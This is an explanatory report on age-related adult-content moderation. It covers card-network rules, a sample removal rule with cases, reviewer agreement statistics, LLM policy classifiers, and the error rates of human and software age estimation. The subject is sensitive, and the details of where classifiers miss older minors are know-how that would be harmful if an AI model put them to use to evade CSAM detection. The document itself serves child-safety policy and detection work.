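Visa (2023) places online adult content in the highest of three risk tiers, along with gambling, pharmacies, and dating and escort services. Visa defines these businesses as legal ones that could process illegal transactions without proper controls. Before a bank can handle payments for an adult site, it has to:

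- obtain Visa's approval for adult content specifically, even if it already has approval for gambling
- examine the site's controls
- confirm to Visa that the site passed, and register it.

The bank then has to certify every year that the site still complies. No government needs to have ordered the site to do anything.

Rule 5.12.7 of the Mastercard (2025) rulebook bans transactions that are illegal or that may damage Mastercard's reputation. A bank that breaks the rule may have to pay $200,000 for each seller involved. If the bank can prove that the practice began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it, the charge may instead be $2,500 a day, so a practice that began 20 days before the notice would cost $50,000. Mastercard can also order an audit at the bank's expense and put the seller on MATCH Pro, a list that banks check before accepting a new seller. For a bank that earns modest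 fees from a small site, dropping the site will often be cheaper than defending it.

Payment processors build the conditions into their own services. CCBill's *Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)* offers sites a complaint link for their footer. CCBill assesses each complaint, tells the site to remove violating material and reports the result to the site's bank, so a viewer's complaint can reach the bank without going through a regulator.

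These rules extend beyond pornography sites. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body whose members sell age checks, pointed out in *Mastercard Specialty Merchant Requirements drive Age Verification* that Mastercard's requirements would also affect dating sites and social media that accept adult uploads. The requirements took effect on 15 October 2021, and Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) still includes a section on online adult businesses. Payment networks have less power over a site that earns most of its money from advertising and takes few card payments.

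Under this pressure, OnlyFans announced in 2021 that it would ban pornography. The company attributed the change to "the requests of our banking partners and payout providers", in a statement quoted by Fight the New Drug, a campaign group. OnlyFans soon abandoned the plan, but it had been prepared to give up most of the adult content its business was built on to keep its banks.

Mastercard's requirement for age records is easy to defend, but rule 5.12.7 is a poor standard for lawful material. It covers images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", and lists the sexual exploitation of a minor as an example. The wording resembles the *Miller* test for obscenity, but it omits literary, political and scientific value, and Mastercard decides instead of a jury. The rule also covers anything else the company considers unacceptable, so a producer can't satisfy it by showing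 that a film is legal.

The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint about Mastercard's adult-content rules in August 2023. The ACLU (2023) wrote that the groups wanted sex workers to live free from discrimination by governments and corporations. Performers have particular reason to worry about card rules because losing access to payments can end their income on several sites at once.

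### The dispute over adult games in 2025

In July 2025 the same system affected lawful games with no human performers. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop processing payments for stores that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship* describes a heavy letter-writing campaign and what it calls a "knee-jerk reaction" from payment processors.

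Valve, which runs the large game store Steam, responded by removing particular games. Itch.io, a store for independent developers, stopped listing adult games in its search results and later began to restore them cautiously. Another store, GOG, gave away 13 adult games in protest.

Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores. Valve replied that it had heard from payment processors and their banks, which had cited rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Both accounts can be true, because processors that fear losing access to the network may act before Mastercard asks them to, especially when the rule is too vague for them to know what it permits.

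This leaves a store with no obvious place to appeal, because the processor can cite the network's rule and the network can say it made no decision about the game. A drawn character also has no age records, so a developer who wanted to show that one was an adult could offer only the story and the character's appearance as evidence. Neither the processor nor Mastercard had published a test for judging that evidence.

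Some of the games may have broken the law in some countries, and a store may decide not to sell fiction about child abuse even where it is legal. But itch.io's temporary measure also hid adult games that had nothing to do with minors. A narrower published rule would have let stores identify the games at issue and leave the rest in search results.

### One film on three services

Suppose a 24-year-old performer, with identity documents on file, plays a 17-year-old in an explicit film with an ordinary modern setting. The seller presents it as fiction, and no jury would find it obscene. A US service may host it, but three services would handle it differently:

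- Facebook removes it because it is explicit. Nobody has to decide how old the performer or her character is.
- RedTube removes it because it depicts a fictional child, even though the performer's documents are in order.
- X could leave it up behind a label, because everyone in it was an adult who consented. A moderator who went by the character's age could instead treat it as depicting a child, suspend the account permanently and report it to NCMEC.

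If the script made the character 19, Facebook would still remove the film, while RedTube could host it with the performer's records and X could allow it with a label. The published child-safety policies of RedTube and X would not change those results even if the performer looked 16. RedTube's age-estimation software might still flag the film, and a moderator would then have to decide how much weight to give her passport.

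## Writing a rule that reviewers and models apply alike

Two careful reviewers can apply the rule "No content that appears to depict minors" to the same film and reach opposite results. Suppose a 24-year-old performer with a passport on file looks about 17 and plays a 22-year-old woman. One reviewer removes the film because she appears to be a minor, and the other keeps it because it depicts an adult. Both have followed the rule, because it doesn't specify whether "depict" refers to the performer or the character, what a reviewer may consider besides the picture, or what happens to the file afterwards.

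To make the rule usable, a service has to choose which kind of age matters, list the evidence that counts, say how to weigh conflicting evidence, state any exceptions and attach an action to each result. A UK service has a further reason to do this well, because Ofcom says a company whose terms prohibit more than the law does can meet its duty to take down illegal material by applying those terms properly. Applying terms that prohibit less than the law does doesn't meet the duty.

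### Words with one meaning

The word "minor" already causes problems. *Terminology Guidelines* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) rates terms green, orange or red according to how safely people can use them. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* recommends these guidelines, known as the Luxembourg guidelines and now in their second edition, to police forces as best practice. They rate "child pornography" red and "child" green, and advise using "child" for anyone under 18. "Age of majority" is orange, partly because people confuse it with the age of sexual consent, which many countries set between 14 and 16.

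A moderation rule can avoid most of this by using the phrase "under 18". It should also avoid "teenager", which covers both 17-year-olds and 19-year-old adults.

Services should be more careful with the guidelines' discussion of digitally generated CSAM, where Greijer and Doek note that such material can include young adults filmed in child-like poses with props. They add that international law doesn't treat this practice uniformly. A broad term may suit a campaign for better laws, but a platform needs a separate label for material showing verified adults, such as "adult portrayed as under 18", to keep this material out of its CSAM reports.

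### Which age governs

The sample rule below is for a service operating in the United States and the UK. It allows verified adults who look young and removes believable portrayals of minors.

The rule for real people depends on their actual age, and appearance is evidence of that age when nobody has proved it. Photorealistic synthetic people have no actual age, so the rule uses their apparent age. Ofcom also counts an image as showing a child if it clearly represents a fictional character who is a child.

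The reviewer considers portrayed age last, as a separate question, and only for people they have already accepted as adults. A reviewer who starts with the story might mistake a real 16-year-old for an adult actor playing a role.

### Recording what is in the file

INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting illegal material, separates describing a file from judging whether it is legal. Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification* explains that a working group examined laws around the world in 2022 and turned the characteristics those laws use to define abuse material into labels with definitions. Analysts can use these labels to record what a file contains. According to INHOPE's *Global Standard Project*, the system then helps determine whether the file is illegal in a given country. The third version, described in INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the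 Universal Classification Schema*, came out in June 2025 with machine-readable labels, which INHOPE supplies on request.

A platform could do the same with adult content that signals youth by recording the age document, the apparent age and the character's age in separate fields. When England's new offence took effect in November 2026, a service with these records could have searched for characters under 16, while one that had recorded only "allowed" would have had to review its films again.

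INTERPOL, the international police organisation, gets consistent decisions differently, by defining a very narrow category. Under the "Baseline" criteria in its *Blocking and categorizing content*, the material must show a real child who appears developmentally prepubescent and contain serious sexual abuse, and three independent reviewers must confirm both points. INTERPOL says material meeting these criteria is illegal in all 196 of its member countries, so network operators can block matching files without checking each country's law.

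The Baseline leaves out the ages that cause most disagreement. An image of a 16-year-old who has been through puberty falls outside it but is still CSAM. A service can use the Baseline to decide which files to handle first, but not to define what it removes.

### Evidence, and what to do when it conflicts

Ofcom asks whether a service has "reasonable grounds to infer" that someone is under 18. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Ofcom calls the bar for CSAM "relatively low". The service considers appearance and context first. If they leave the age unclear, it can turn to the other grounds described earlier, such as age checks and complaints, though these don't all carry the same weight.

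If someone reports an image of themselves and says they were under 18 at the time, the service has grounds to treat it as showing a child. A report from someone else can also provide grounds, unless an age check indicates that the person shown is an adult or that person has reported being 18 or over at the time. Ofcom encourages services to check such claims with the person shown where they can.

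Read literally, the guidance lets an age check override a stranger's report but not a report from the person in the image. This makes sense because a victim may know, for example, that the passport on file belonged to her older sister. An adult could lie to get a video removed, and the service might then send the police a mistaken report, but leaving up a real child's image is worse. The person's statement has to come in a report or complaint, so a line of dialogue doesn't count.

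Most evidence is weaker than this. Suppose that 1% of a site's unverified files show someone under 18, and that a certain kind of cue, such as a comment about the person's school year, accompanies 60% of those files and 20% of files showing adults. The cue is three times as common with minors, so it multiplies the odds by three. These figures are invented:

| Independent cues | Odds that the person is under 18 | Probability |
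|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Five | 243 to 99 | 71% |

With one cue, the person is therefore still very probably an adult, but with five, the person is likely to be a child. The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent. Four comments that repeat the first add no evidence, and neither does a caption that the uploader has copied into the title.

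By the same arithmetic, a stated age of 18 can't settle a case. Anyone can type it, and people who upload illegal material have the strongest reason to. If a stated age of 18 accompanies 95% of files showing adults and 90% of files showing minors, it lowers the 71% in the last row to 70%. A matched identity document is much stronger evidence because it is far harder to produce for a child.

Costumes and sets need separate treatment. A school uniform is evidence about the character but only weak evidence of the performer's age. Even the character's age is unclear from a uniform alone, but a uniform, a classroom and a conversation about exams together imply someone of school age. The rule also has to cover ambiguous words, and a single instruction about them can matter a great deal, as with xAI's instruction to its Grok model.

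### The rule written out

This version covers images and video:

1. If a person shown in the file reports that they were under 18 when it was recorded, treat them as under 18.
2. Otherwise, treat a real person as an adult if a reviewer has matched an identity document to the person and the recording date, and the document proves that they were 18 or over.
3. Without such a document, treat a real person as under 18 if an age check or account details indicate it, if somebody else's report does and nothing listed by Ofcom outweighs it, or if a reasonable viewer would take them for under 18.
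4. Treat a synthetic or drawn figure as under 18 if that is the main impression it gives, whatever age a caption or prompt states.
5. Treat an adult as portrayed as under 18 if the title, caption or dialogue gives such an age, or if several elements of the film together imply one. This clause does not apply if the performer is so clearly mature that no viewer could believe the portrayal.
6. Under clauses 1, 3 and 4, remove the file and report it where the law requires. Under clause 5, remove it without reporting it as CSAM. Otherwise leave it up, except where local law prohibits it.

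The exception in clause 5 resembles the "fanciful" exclusion in English law. It never applies to someone whom clauses 1 to 4 treat as under 18, so an uploader can't use it to excuse an image of a possible child as obvious pretence. If clauses 1 to 3 don't settle a real person's age, the service needs a default rule.

The last words of clause 6 allow for laws such as section 67H, under which the service may have to withhold a film in England and Wales even though clause 2 treats the performer as an adult.

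### Five cases

| Case | What the reviewer knows | Deciding clause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who could be 17 or 22 | The caption gives her age as 18. There is no document, and a classmate has reported that she is 16. | 3 | Remove and report |
| A verified adult who looks young | A matched document shows that she was 24. She plays an adult. | 2 | Leave up, subject to local law |
| A verified adult playing a minor | A matched document shows that she was 24. The script makes her character 17, in an ordinary setting. | 5 | Remove, no CSAM report |
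| A mature adult in costume | He looks about 45. A school uniform is the only sign of youth. | Exception in 5 | Leave up |
| A photorealistic synthetic figure | The figure looks about 15. The caption gives the age as 18. | 4 | Remove and report |

The second and third cases may involve the same performer with the same passport. Only her role changes the outcome.

Changing one fact in each case shows which evidence matters. If the classmate had not reported the stranger, nothing would settle the stranger's age, and the reviewer would have to use the default. If the verified adult's document showed that she turned 18 last month but the recording was a year old, she would have been 17 when it was made, and the service would have to remove and report a file it had treated as lawful. The mature adult's material would stay up even if the script made his character 14, but the same script with a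 performer who looked 20 would fall under clause 5.

### Measuring whether reviewers agree

To find out whether the rule works, a service can have two reviewers apply it separately to the same files. In this invented test, they sort 100 files:

| | Reviewer B: under 18 | Reviewer B: adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: under 18 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: adult | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

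The two reviewers agree on 90 files, but most of the files are easy, and each reviewer chose "adult" 90% of the time. Two people who labeled files at random in those proportions would agree on "under 18" for 1% of files (0.10 × 0.10) and on "adult" for 81% (0.90 × 0.90), or 82% altogether.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

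Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common convention, values above 0.60 are "substantial" and those above 0.80 "almost perfect". The figure is low despite 90% agreement because each reviewer treated ten people as under 18, but they agreed on only five of them.

Kappa also depends on the mix of files. If the reviewers had agreed on 45 files in each category and disagreed on the other ten, five in each direction, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. When a label is very rare, kappa can be very low despite high agreement. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports a label on which two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time but kappa was nearly zero. A service should therefore test its rule on a sample with many difficult cases and publish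 the full table with kappa.

The pattern of disagreement is often more useful than the agreement score. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two lawyers sorted 447 paragraphs by whether a legal privilege applied. They agreed on 372 of them, for a kappa of 0.67. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the same lawyer said the privilege applied and the other said it didn't. Many of the disagreements came from one type of document, for which the law was unsettled. If most disagreements on a pornography site concerned costumes, improving clause 5 would help more than further training.

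Revising the instructions can improve agreement substantially. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three batches of 50 documents, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each batch. A version of kappa for larger groups rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a similar measure of agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds, most sharply after the researchers specified which topics were in scope. It fell to 0.310 in the next round, and the researchers found that one annotator's work had been inconsistent throughout.

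Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as the Puerto Rico prosecution showed, so for real people a service also has to compare their decisions with known birth dates.

### Classifiers that read the rule

As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people train a traditional classifier by labeling thousands of examples under the written rule. The classifier learns whatever pattern separates the examples that break the rule from those that don't, without using the text of the rule itself. If a company changes the age limit for fictional characters, it has to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

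gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that anyone can download. A developer gives the model a policy and the content together. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then outputs its decision and reasoning. The developer can edit a clause in the policy and rerun the same files immediately.

The models are text-only, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). They can apply clause 5 to a title or transcript, but they can't judge a face for clause 3. Shieldstral, a more recent model from Mistral, can also take images. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes giving it the full policy and a social media post, and asking whether the post belonged in one category at a time, so with ten categories each post needed ten calls to the model.

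OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%. Because a single mismatch fails the whole item, the models may still apply each policy correctly more than half the time. The results suggest that a service should check each clause separately.

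OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models, and that reading a policy for every file takes a lot of time and computing power. In some areas, the company first uses a small, fast classifier to find relevant content, then has a reasoning model examine it. An adult site could do the same, sending a film to the slower model only if its title or transcript contained a possible reference to age.

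### What a change of wording does

A model given a policy may still judge content by what it learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with safety policies that differed from the usual ones, for instance by treating a normally prohibited category as safe. The models mostly applied their existing standards for what was unsafe.

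This is a particular risk for clause 2. Models learn to treat any combination of sex and apparent youth as dangerous, so one may flag a verified adult's film even when the policy allows it and the document is valid. A service should include many such films in its tests. It can't rely on the model's explanation to reveal the problem, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not reflect the policy supplied.

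Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that models do respond to some policy changes. They asked models to judge records of AI agents' actions under strict and lenient versions of a policy. Switching to the lenient version changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. This result may differ from Alloula's because both versions covered the same risks and varied only in how serious a violation had to be to count.

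Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also altered verdicts. Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so Weng and colleagues measured that variation first. Equivalent rewrites changed up to a further 9.1% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions from within the rules to a section at the front was the most disruptive edit for three of the four main models. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond its normal variation, although some of the verdicts that did change concerned clear cases.

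The exception for mature adults in clause 5 could therefore work differently if an editor moved it to the top of the page. The experiment didn't involve sexual content, so a service would have to measure the effect on its own files.

Smaller and older models can be much more sensitive to how the prompt is written. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction cut one model's false-alarm rate on a test set from 97% to 49%. For another model, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%.

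Some edits that look cosmetic change the rule. To confirm that two versions were equivalent, Weng and colleagues had three people compare them on six points: how binding the rule is, what it covers, its exceptions, who has to prove what, the default, and the threshold for a violation. An editor can use the same checklist. "Remove the file unless a document proves that she was an adult" and "leave the file up unless there is evidence that she was a child" might both pass as summaries of clause 3, but they give opposite results for a stranger who has no document and whose age is unclear from her appearance.

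Developers have tried to make models follow a policy's text more closely. *CoPE* (2025) describes training a model on identical content labeled differently under slightly different policies, so that it could succeed only by reading the policy. *LPG* (2026) warns that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy, and proposes having the model select the relevant items before it decides and then name the one violated. A service can adapt this by numbering its clauses and requiring both reviewers and models to cite a clause number with every decision. If a reviewer cites clause 3 and a model cites clause 5, both would remove the film, but only the reviewer would report it.

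## How well people and software judge age

The sample rule treats someone without documents as under 18 if a reasonable viewer would think they are under 18. Viewers often misjudge the age of people in their late teens and early twenties. In one experiment, paediatricians judged most of the adult women they saw to be under 18. The best face-analysis software is still off by about two years on average for people aged 18 to 24.

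### Doctors judging adult women

Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, tested whether medical experts could judge the age of physically mature people in pornography. According to *Use of Tanner stages to estimate chronological age in alleged child pornography* (Oliván-Gonzalvo, Sánchez-Quiroz and de la Parte-Serna, 2021), the researchers showed photographs of 11 adult women from authorised pornographic websites to 28 people in Italy and 23 in Germany. The table shows how often each group wrongly judged a woman to be under 18.

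| Observers | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic pathologists | 31% | 49% |
| Paediatricians | 73% | 95% |
| Gynaecologists | 69% | 91% |
| People without medical training | 50% | 76% |

Paediatricians and gynaecologists did worse than people with no medical training. Some groups were tiny, and the German figure for gynaecologists comes from only two people. But in every group, the German observers were at least 18 percentage points more likely than the Italians to judge that the same photographs showed a minor.

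The experiment measured only how often observers mistook adults for minors, because none of the photographs showed a minor. An observer who called everyone an adult would have scored perfectly, but would miss every child in a real investigation. The pathologists may have been better at judging age, or they may just have been more willing to answer "adult".

In a later study that Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues reviewed, the paediatrician Arlan Rosenbloom showed 16 paediatric endocrinologists, who specialise in growth and puberty, pictures of ten adult women from legal sites that promote youthful images. Of the 160 judgements, 69% put the woman under 18, the same mistake that the "100 percent sure" paediatrician made in the Puerto Rico prosecution. The rate would be much lower for adults in general, but it is a fair warning for adult content that signals youth, because its producers also choose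 performers who look young.

### Why puberty stages don't give an age

Expert witnesses have often based age estimates on the Tanner stages, a five-step scale of physical development from before puberty to full maturity. In 1998 Rosenbloom and James Tanner, the scale's namesake, warned doctors in a letter to the journal *Pediatrics* not to use it to estimate age. Doctors designed the scale for patients whose age they already know, to check whether a child is developing early or late. No equation converts a stage into an age. Even if one existed, errors in judging the stage would produce large errors in the age, and working from a photograph instead of an examination makes those errors worse by an unknown amount.

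A doctor named Kutz replied that some laws depend only on whether a person appears to be under 18, and that physical development is a reasonable part of judging that. This is a good answer for such laws, including some described earlier. But it also weakens the case for calling a doctor, since deciding how old someone looks to a reasonable person doesn't require a specialist. Kutz himself advised great care with anyone who appears to be at the third stage or beyond.

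*Tanner stage 4 breast development in adults* (*Pediatrics*, 2012) tested the common claim that the fourth stage of development shows a person is under 18. Four specialists separately examined published images of 547 adult women. For 26.5% of the women, at least one specialist chose the fourth stage instead of the fifth, but at least three did so for only about 10%. Requiring a majority would therefore have removed most of the errors that a single expert could have brought into court, but would still have placed about one adult woman in ten at a stage that witnesses had presented as proof of childhood.

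Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues conclude that the stages can't establish age once a person is well into puberty. Before then, they may help show that someone is under 18, but not their exact age. The method therefore works best for young children, whom most viewers would recognise as children anyway, and fails for people well into puberty, for whom this rule is hard to apply.

### Faces, and agreement between analysts

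People do better with ordinary pictures of children's faces. For *The Dartmouth Database of Children’s Faces*, raters estimated the ages of 80 children between 6 and 16. Their average estimate for a child was off by 1.36 years on average, and the largest errors were a little over three years. Averaging several raters' estimates cancels some of their individual mistakes, so one moderator would probably do worse.

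*The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases*, a 2014 pilot study by Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues, tested experts and software on frontal pictures of 50 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The experts were wrong by 1.63 years on average, and the software did slightly better. The researchers considered faces a reasonably accurate guide to age up to 18 and suggested using them for preliminary screening. This would help police sort thousands of files, because an error of a year and a half rarely matters for a child of 11, though it matters a great deal for someone who may be 17 or 19.

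When researchers don't know the birth date of the person pictured, they can measure only whether analysts agree. In a study by Berkowitz and colleagues, which the 2021 review also covers, three paediatricians estimated the ages of 44 children and adolescents in confiscated photographs. All three gave the same age for 20% of them, and ages within two years of each other, such as 16, 17 and 18, for 76%.

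*The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) compared how five people sorted files from one British criminal case. One was a researcher who had spent more than eight years in a national child abuse unit. The others worked for a police force but did not analyse such images in their current jobs. Each pair sorted between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same files, with considerable agreement and considerable disagreement.

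The researchers then discussed examples with the four police employees, including 36 images that had divided the group. Most of the difficulties concerned the young person's stage of development or an ambiguous context. But each person had recorded only whether a file was an indecent image of a child, so two people who gave different answers might have disagreed about age, indecency or both. A platform that records apparent age in its own field, as suggested earlier, can find out which judgement needs better instructions.

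### How software estimates age

To train a face-based age estimator, developers collect photographs of people whose ages they know. The model estimates an age for each face, and the training software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can estimate the age of someone who was not in the training photographs, without needing to know who the person is.

Developers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between estimated and actual age, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose two estimators each process four 17-year-olds:

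| | Estimates | Mean absolute error | Estimated at 18 or over | Estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 15, 15, 19, 19 | 2 years | 2 | 0 |
| Estimator B | 17, 17, 17, 25 | 2 years | 1 | 1 |

Estimators A and B have the same average error. At a limit of 18, A misses more minors than B, but at a limit of 25, A misses none and B misses one. A service can't choose between them without knowing its age limit and how each estimator's errors are distributed.

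### NIST's results on either side of 18

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimators that developers submit. The August 2025 update of its report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 algorithms. NIST ran them on millions of mugshots, visa photographs, immigration-office photographs and webcam pictures from border crossings.

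Many of its results concern a limit of 25, because shops and websites often ask anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove they are 18. NIST calls a minor who passes as 25 a "false positive". In content moderation, that is the error that produces a false negative, because a system that relied on the estimate would treat the minor as an adult. The table shows five of the algorithms on the immigration-office photographs:

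| Algorithm | Mean absolute error, ages 18–24 | 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over | 18-year-olds | 20-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.2 years | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| idemia-002 | 2.6 years | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| roc-001 | 3.2 years | 6.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| neurotechnology-001 | 3.2 years | 16.9% | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| hzailu-001 | 5.9 years | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The third and fourth algorithms have the same average error, yet neurotechnology-001 lets through about two and a half times as many 17-year-olds as the other. No algorithm in the table shows a sharp change at 18. Regula's estimates reach 25 for 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 4.0% of 18-year-olds, although the law treats the two groups very differently. Regula's software also puts 88% of 20-year-olds below 25, so a limit of 25 stops most young adults too.

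Age estimation software is improving. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, a new algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate of minors passing as 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

Accuracy also depends on the person's age. In visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by an average of about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Appearance changes more slowly after infancy, so someone of 18 can look much like someone of 23.

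### Differences by sex, region and image quality

Thirty of the 33 algorithms estimated girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over more often than boys of the same ages. Hanaoka and colleagues also compared people by region of birth, as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Regula's algorithm put about 7% of 17-year-old girls from East Africa at 25 or over, compared with about 2% of girls from Eastern Europe and 1.3% from East Asia. The rate for boys from these regions was 0.3% or lower.

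Newer software can reduce errors for one group but not for another. Neurotechnology's first algorithm judged 84% of 17-year-old boys from West Africa to be 25 or over. Its second reduced that to 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys barely changed, going from 36% to 37%. A service that updates its software therefore has to repeat its tests for every group.

Picture quality affects accuracy even when the people are similar. The border photographs came from webcams and had lower contrast and more turned heads than the immigration-office ones. For people aged 18 to 24, Jumio's average error rose from 3.4 years on the office photographs to 5.6 on the border ones, while Innovatrics' newer algorithm had an average error of 2.3 years on the first set and 2.4 on the second. According to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, NIST has since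 begun to report errors by the number of pixels between a person's eyes, a measure of how much detail the face contains.

### From portraits to sexual material

Even in NIST's webcam pictures, people are facing an official and want the picture to be usable. In sexual material, the face may be turned away, poorly lit or outside the frame, and the estimator may give an inaccurate age or none. A system must not treat a missing estimate as evidence that someone is an adult. NIST also did not measure how disguises or cosmetics affect estimates, and performers often wear make-up.

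Video gives software many views of a face, but it can misjudge the age in any of them. When NIST processed a one-minute video of one of its researchers, the estimates varied considerably from frame to frame, even while he was almost still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. Using the lowest estimate from thousands of frames would wrongly flag many adults, and using the highest would miss minors. The median of the clear frames would be more stable.

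Software can estimate a person's age consistently and still be wrong. NIST also used 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The six algorithms in the original test nearly always overestimated his age, often by around five years. If software consistently underestimates a performer's age, analysing more pictures of her won't correct the error.

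Age-estimation software is more likely to misclassify adult performers as minors when producers choose them for looking young. Suppose the software puts 5% of 22-year-olds under 18, or 50 out of 1,000. If a producer hires the 100 who look youngest, and the software responds to the same features as the producer, all 50 could be in that group. The same software would then have a 50% error rate among the performers.

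Drawings and photorealistic synthetic people have no birth date to compare with an estimate, so a developer can only ask viewers how old a figure looks and measure how closely the software matches their answers. An estimator trained on birth dates is meant to predict actual age instead. If a real 24-year-old looks 17, it should output 24, but a law about apparent age requires an estimate closer to 17. Clauses 3 and 4 of the sample rule both depend on appearance, so a service needs to test its software against viewers' impressions as well as birth dates.

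### Two ways to build an image classifier

*Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* uses one model to score sexual content and another to estimate age. Developers can train both without CSAM, using lawful adult pornography and ordinary photographs of people whose ages they know. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) also starts from software made for adult material.

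Errors in the two parts compound. If the first model recognises 95% of sexual images and the second puts 80% of 16- and 17-year-olds under 18, the system finds only 76% of sexual images of that age group, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping the parts separate also lets a site replace the age estimate with a performer's real age when she has a matched passport, while keeping the score for sexual content.

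In the other design, a police unit or another authorised body trains a single classifier on CSAM that it lawfully holds, together with adult pornography and harmless pictures. The model can use the whole image, so it may work when no face is visible. But people have to label the training images, and the model will reproduce their mistakes. If the adult examples show only mature-looking people, the model may misclassify youthful adults as children.

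There is little public evidence on how the two designs compare. The accuracy of the two-model system depends on which age estimator the developer adds, and a single figure for the other design could be misleading. If a test contains 90 images of young children and 10 of people aged 16 or 17, a classifier that finds 89 of the young children and 5 of the older teenagers has a recall of 94%, even though it misses half of the older teenagers. A useful comparison would run both designs on the same files and report results separately for minors aged 16 or 17 and verified adults aged 18 to 22.

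### Text that involves minors

For text, the software has no face to analyse and has to rely on what the words state or imply. If people label the training passages under a definition such as "sexual content involving anyone under 18", their labels will be consistent only if it specifies whether "anyone" includes fictional characters and adults playing a role. Three kinds of passage show the difficulty:

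| Passage | Who is under 18? | Why a classifier may get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A novel gives a character's age as 16 | A fictional character | The age may appear chapters before the sexual content |
| Two adults agree that one will play a student | Nobody, although the role may be a minor | The software may see the role-play without the agreement |
| An adult describes abuse they suffered at 15 | A real person, at the time | The words resemble sexual content, but the writer may be asking for help |

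Role-play is especially easy to misjudge because the same sentence can be fiction, a conversation between adults or a message to a real child. Developers should therefore test role-play by adults separately, with and without the earlier messages that show everyone's age. Overall accuracy can be high despite these errors if nearly all the test passages are easy.

Some classifiers use the words in a file's metadata, the information stored with it, instead of a full text. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes one. Such classifiers can help police prioritise files, but a description may be wrong about what a file shows, or as ambiguous about age as the pornography titles discussed earlier.

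### Which adults are most likely to be misjudged

NIST's results by region mainly show which minors pass as adults, and we can't infer from them which adults the software would mistake for minors. If few 17-year-olds from a region pass as 25, the software may be more accurate for that group, or it may underestimate the age of everyone in it. To tell which, a service would need error rates for verified adults from each group.

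Biometric Update reports that in the May 2026 results, Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly placed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men below the age limit. Some face-based systems may therefore be more likely to misjudge young-looking men than young-looking women as under the limit. The experiments with doctors used only pictures of women, so they can't show whether human reviewers' errors also differ by sex.

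Evidence on build and disability is weaker. Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues list obesity, chronic malnutrition and illness among the factors that affect when and how people develop, and note differences between ethnic groups. A small adult, or one whose condition affected growth or puberty, could easily look younger to a reviewer who relies on physical development. NIST's main comparisons cover age, sex, region of birth and image quality, but not height, build or disability, and its records of sex don't identify transgender people. A low average error therefore doesn't show that the software is fair to adults in these groups.

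For adults from groups whose age is often underestimated, checking an age document is better protection than asking a second reviewer, who may be misled by the same features. A site could also invite verified adults from these groups to take part in its tests and count how often reviewers and software judge them to be under 18.

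## Setting the threshold and the default when age is uncertain

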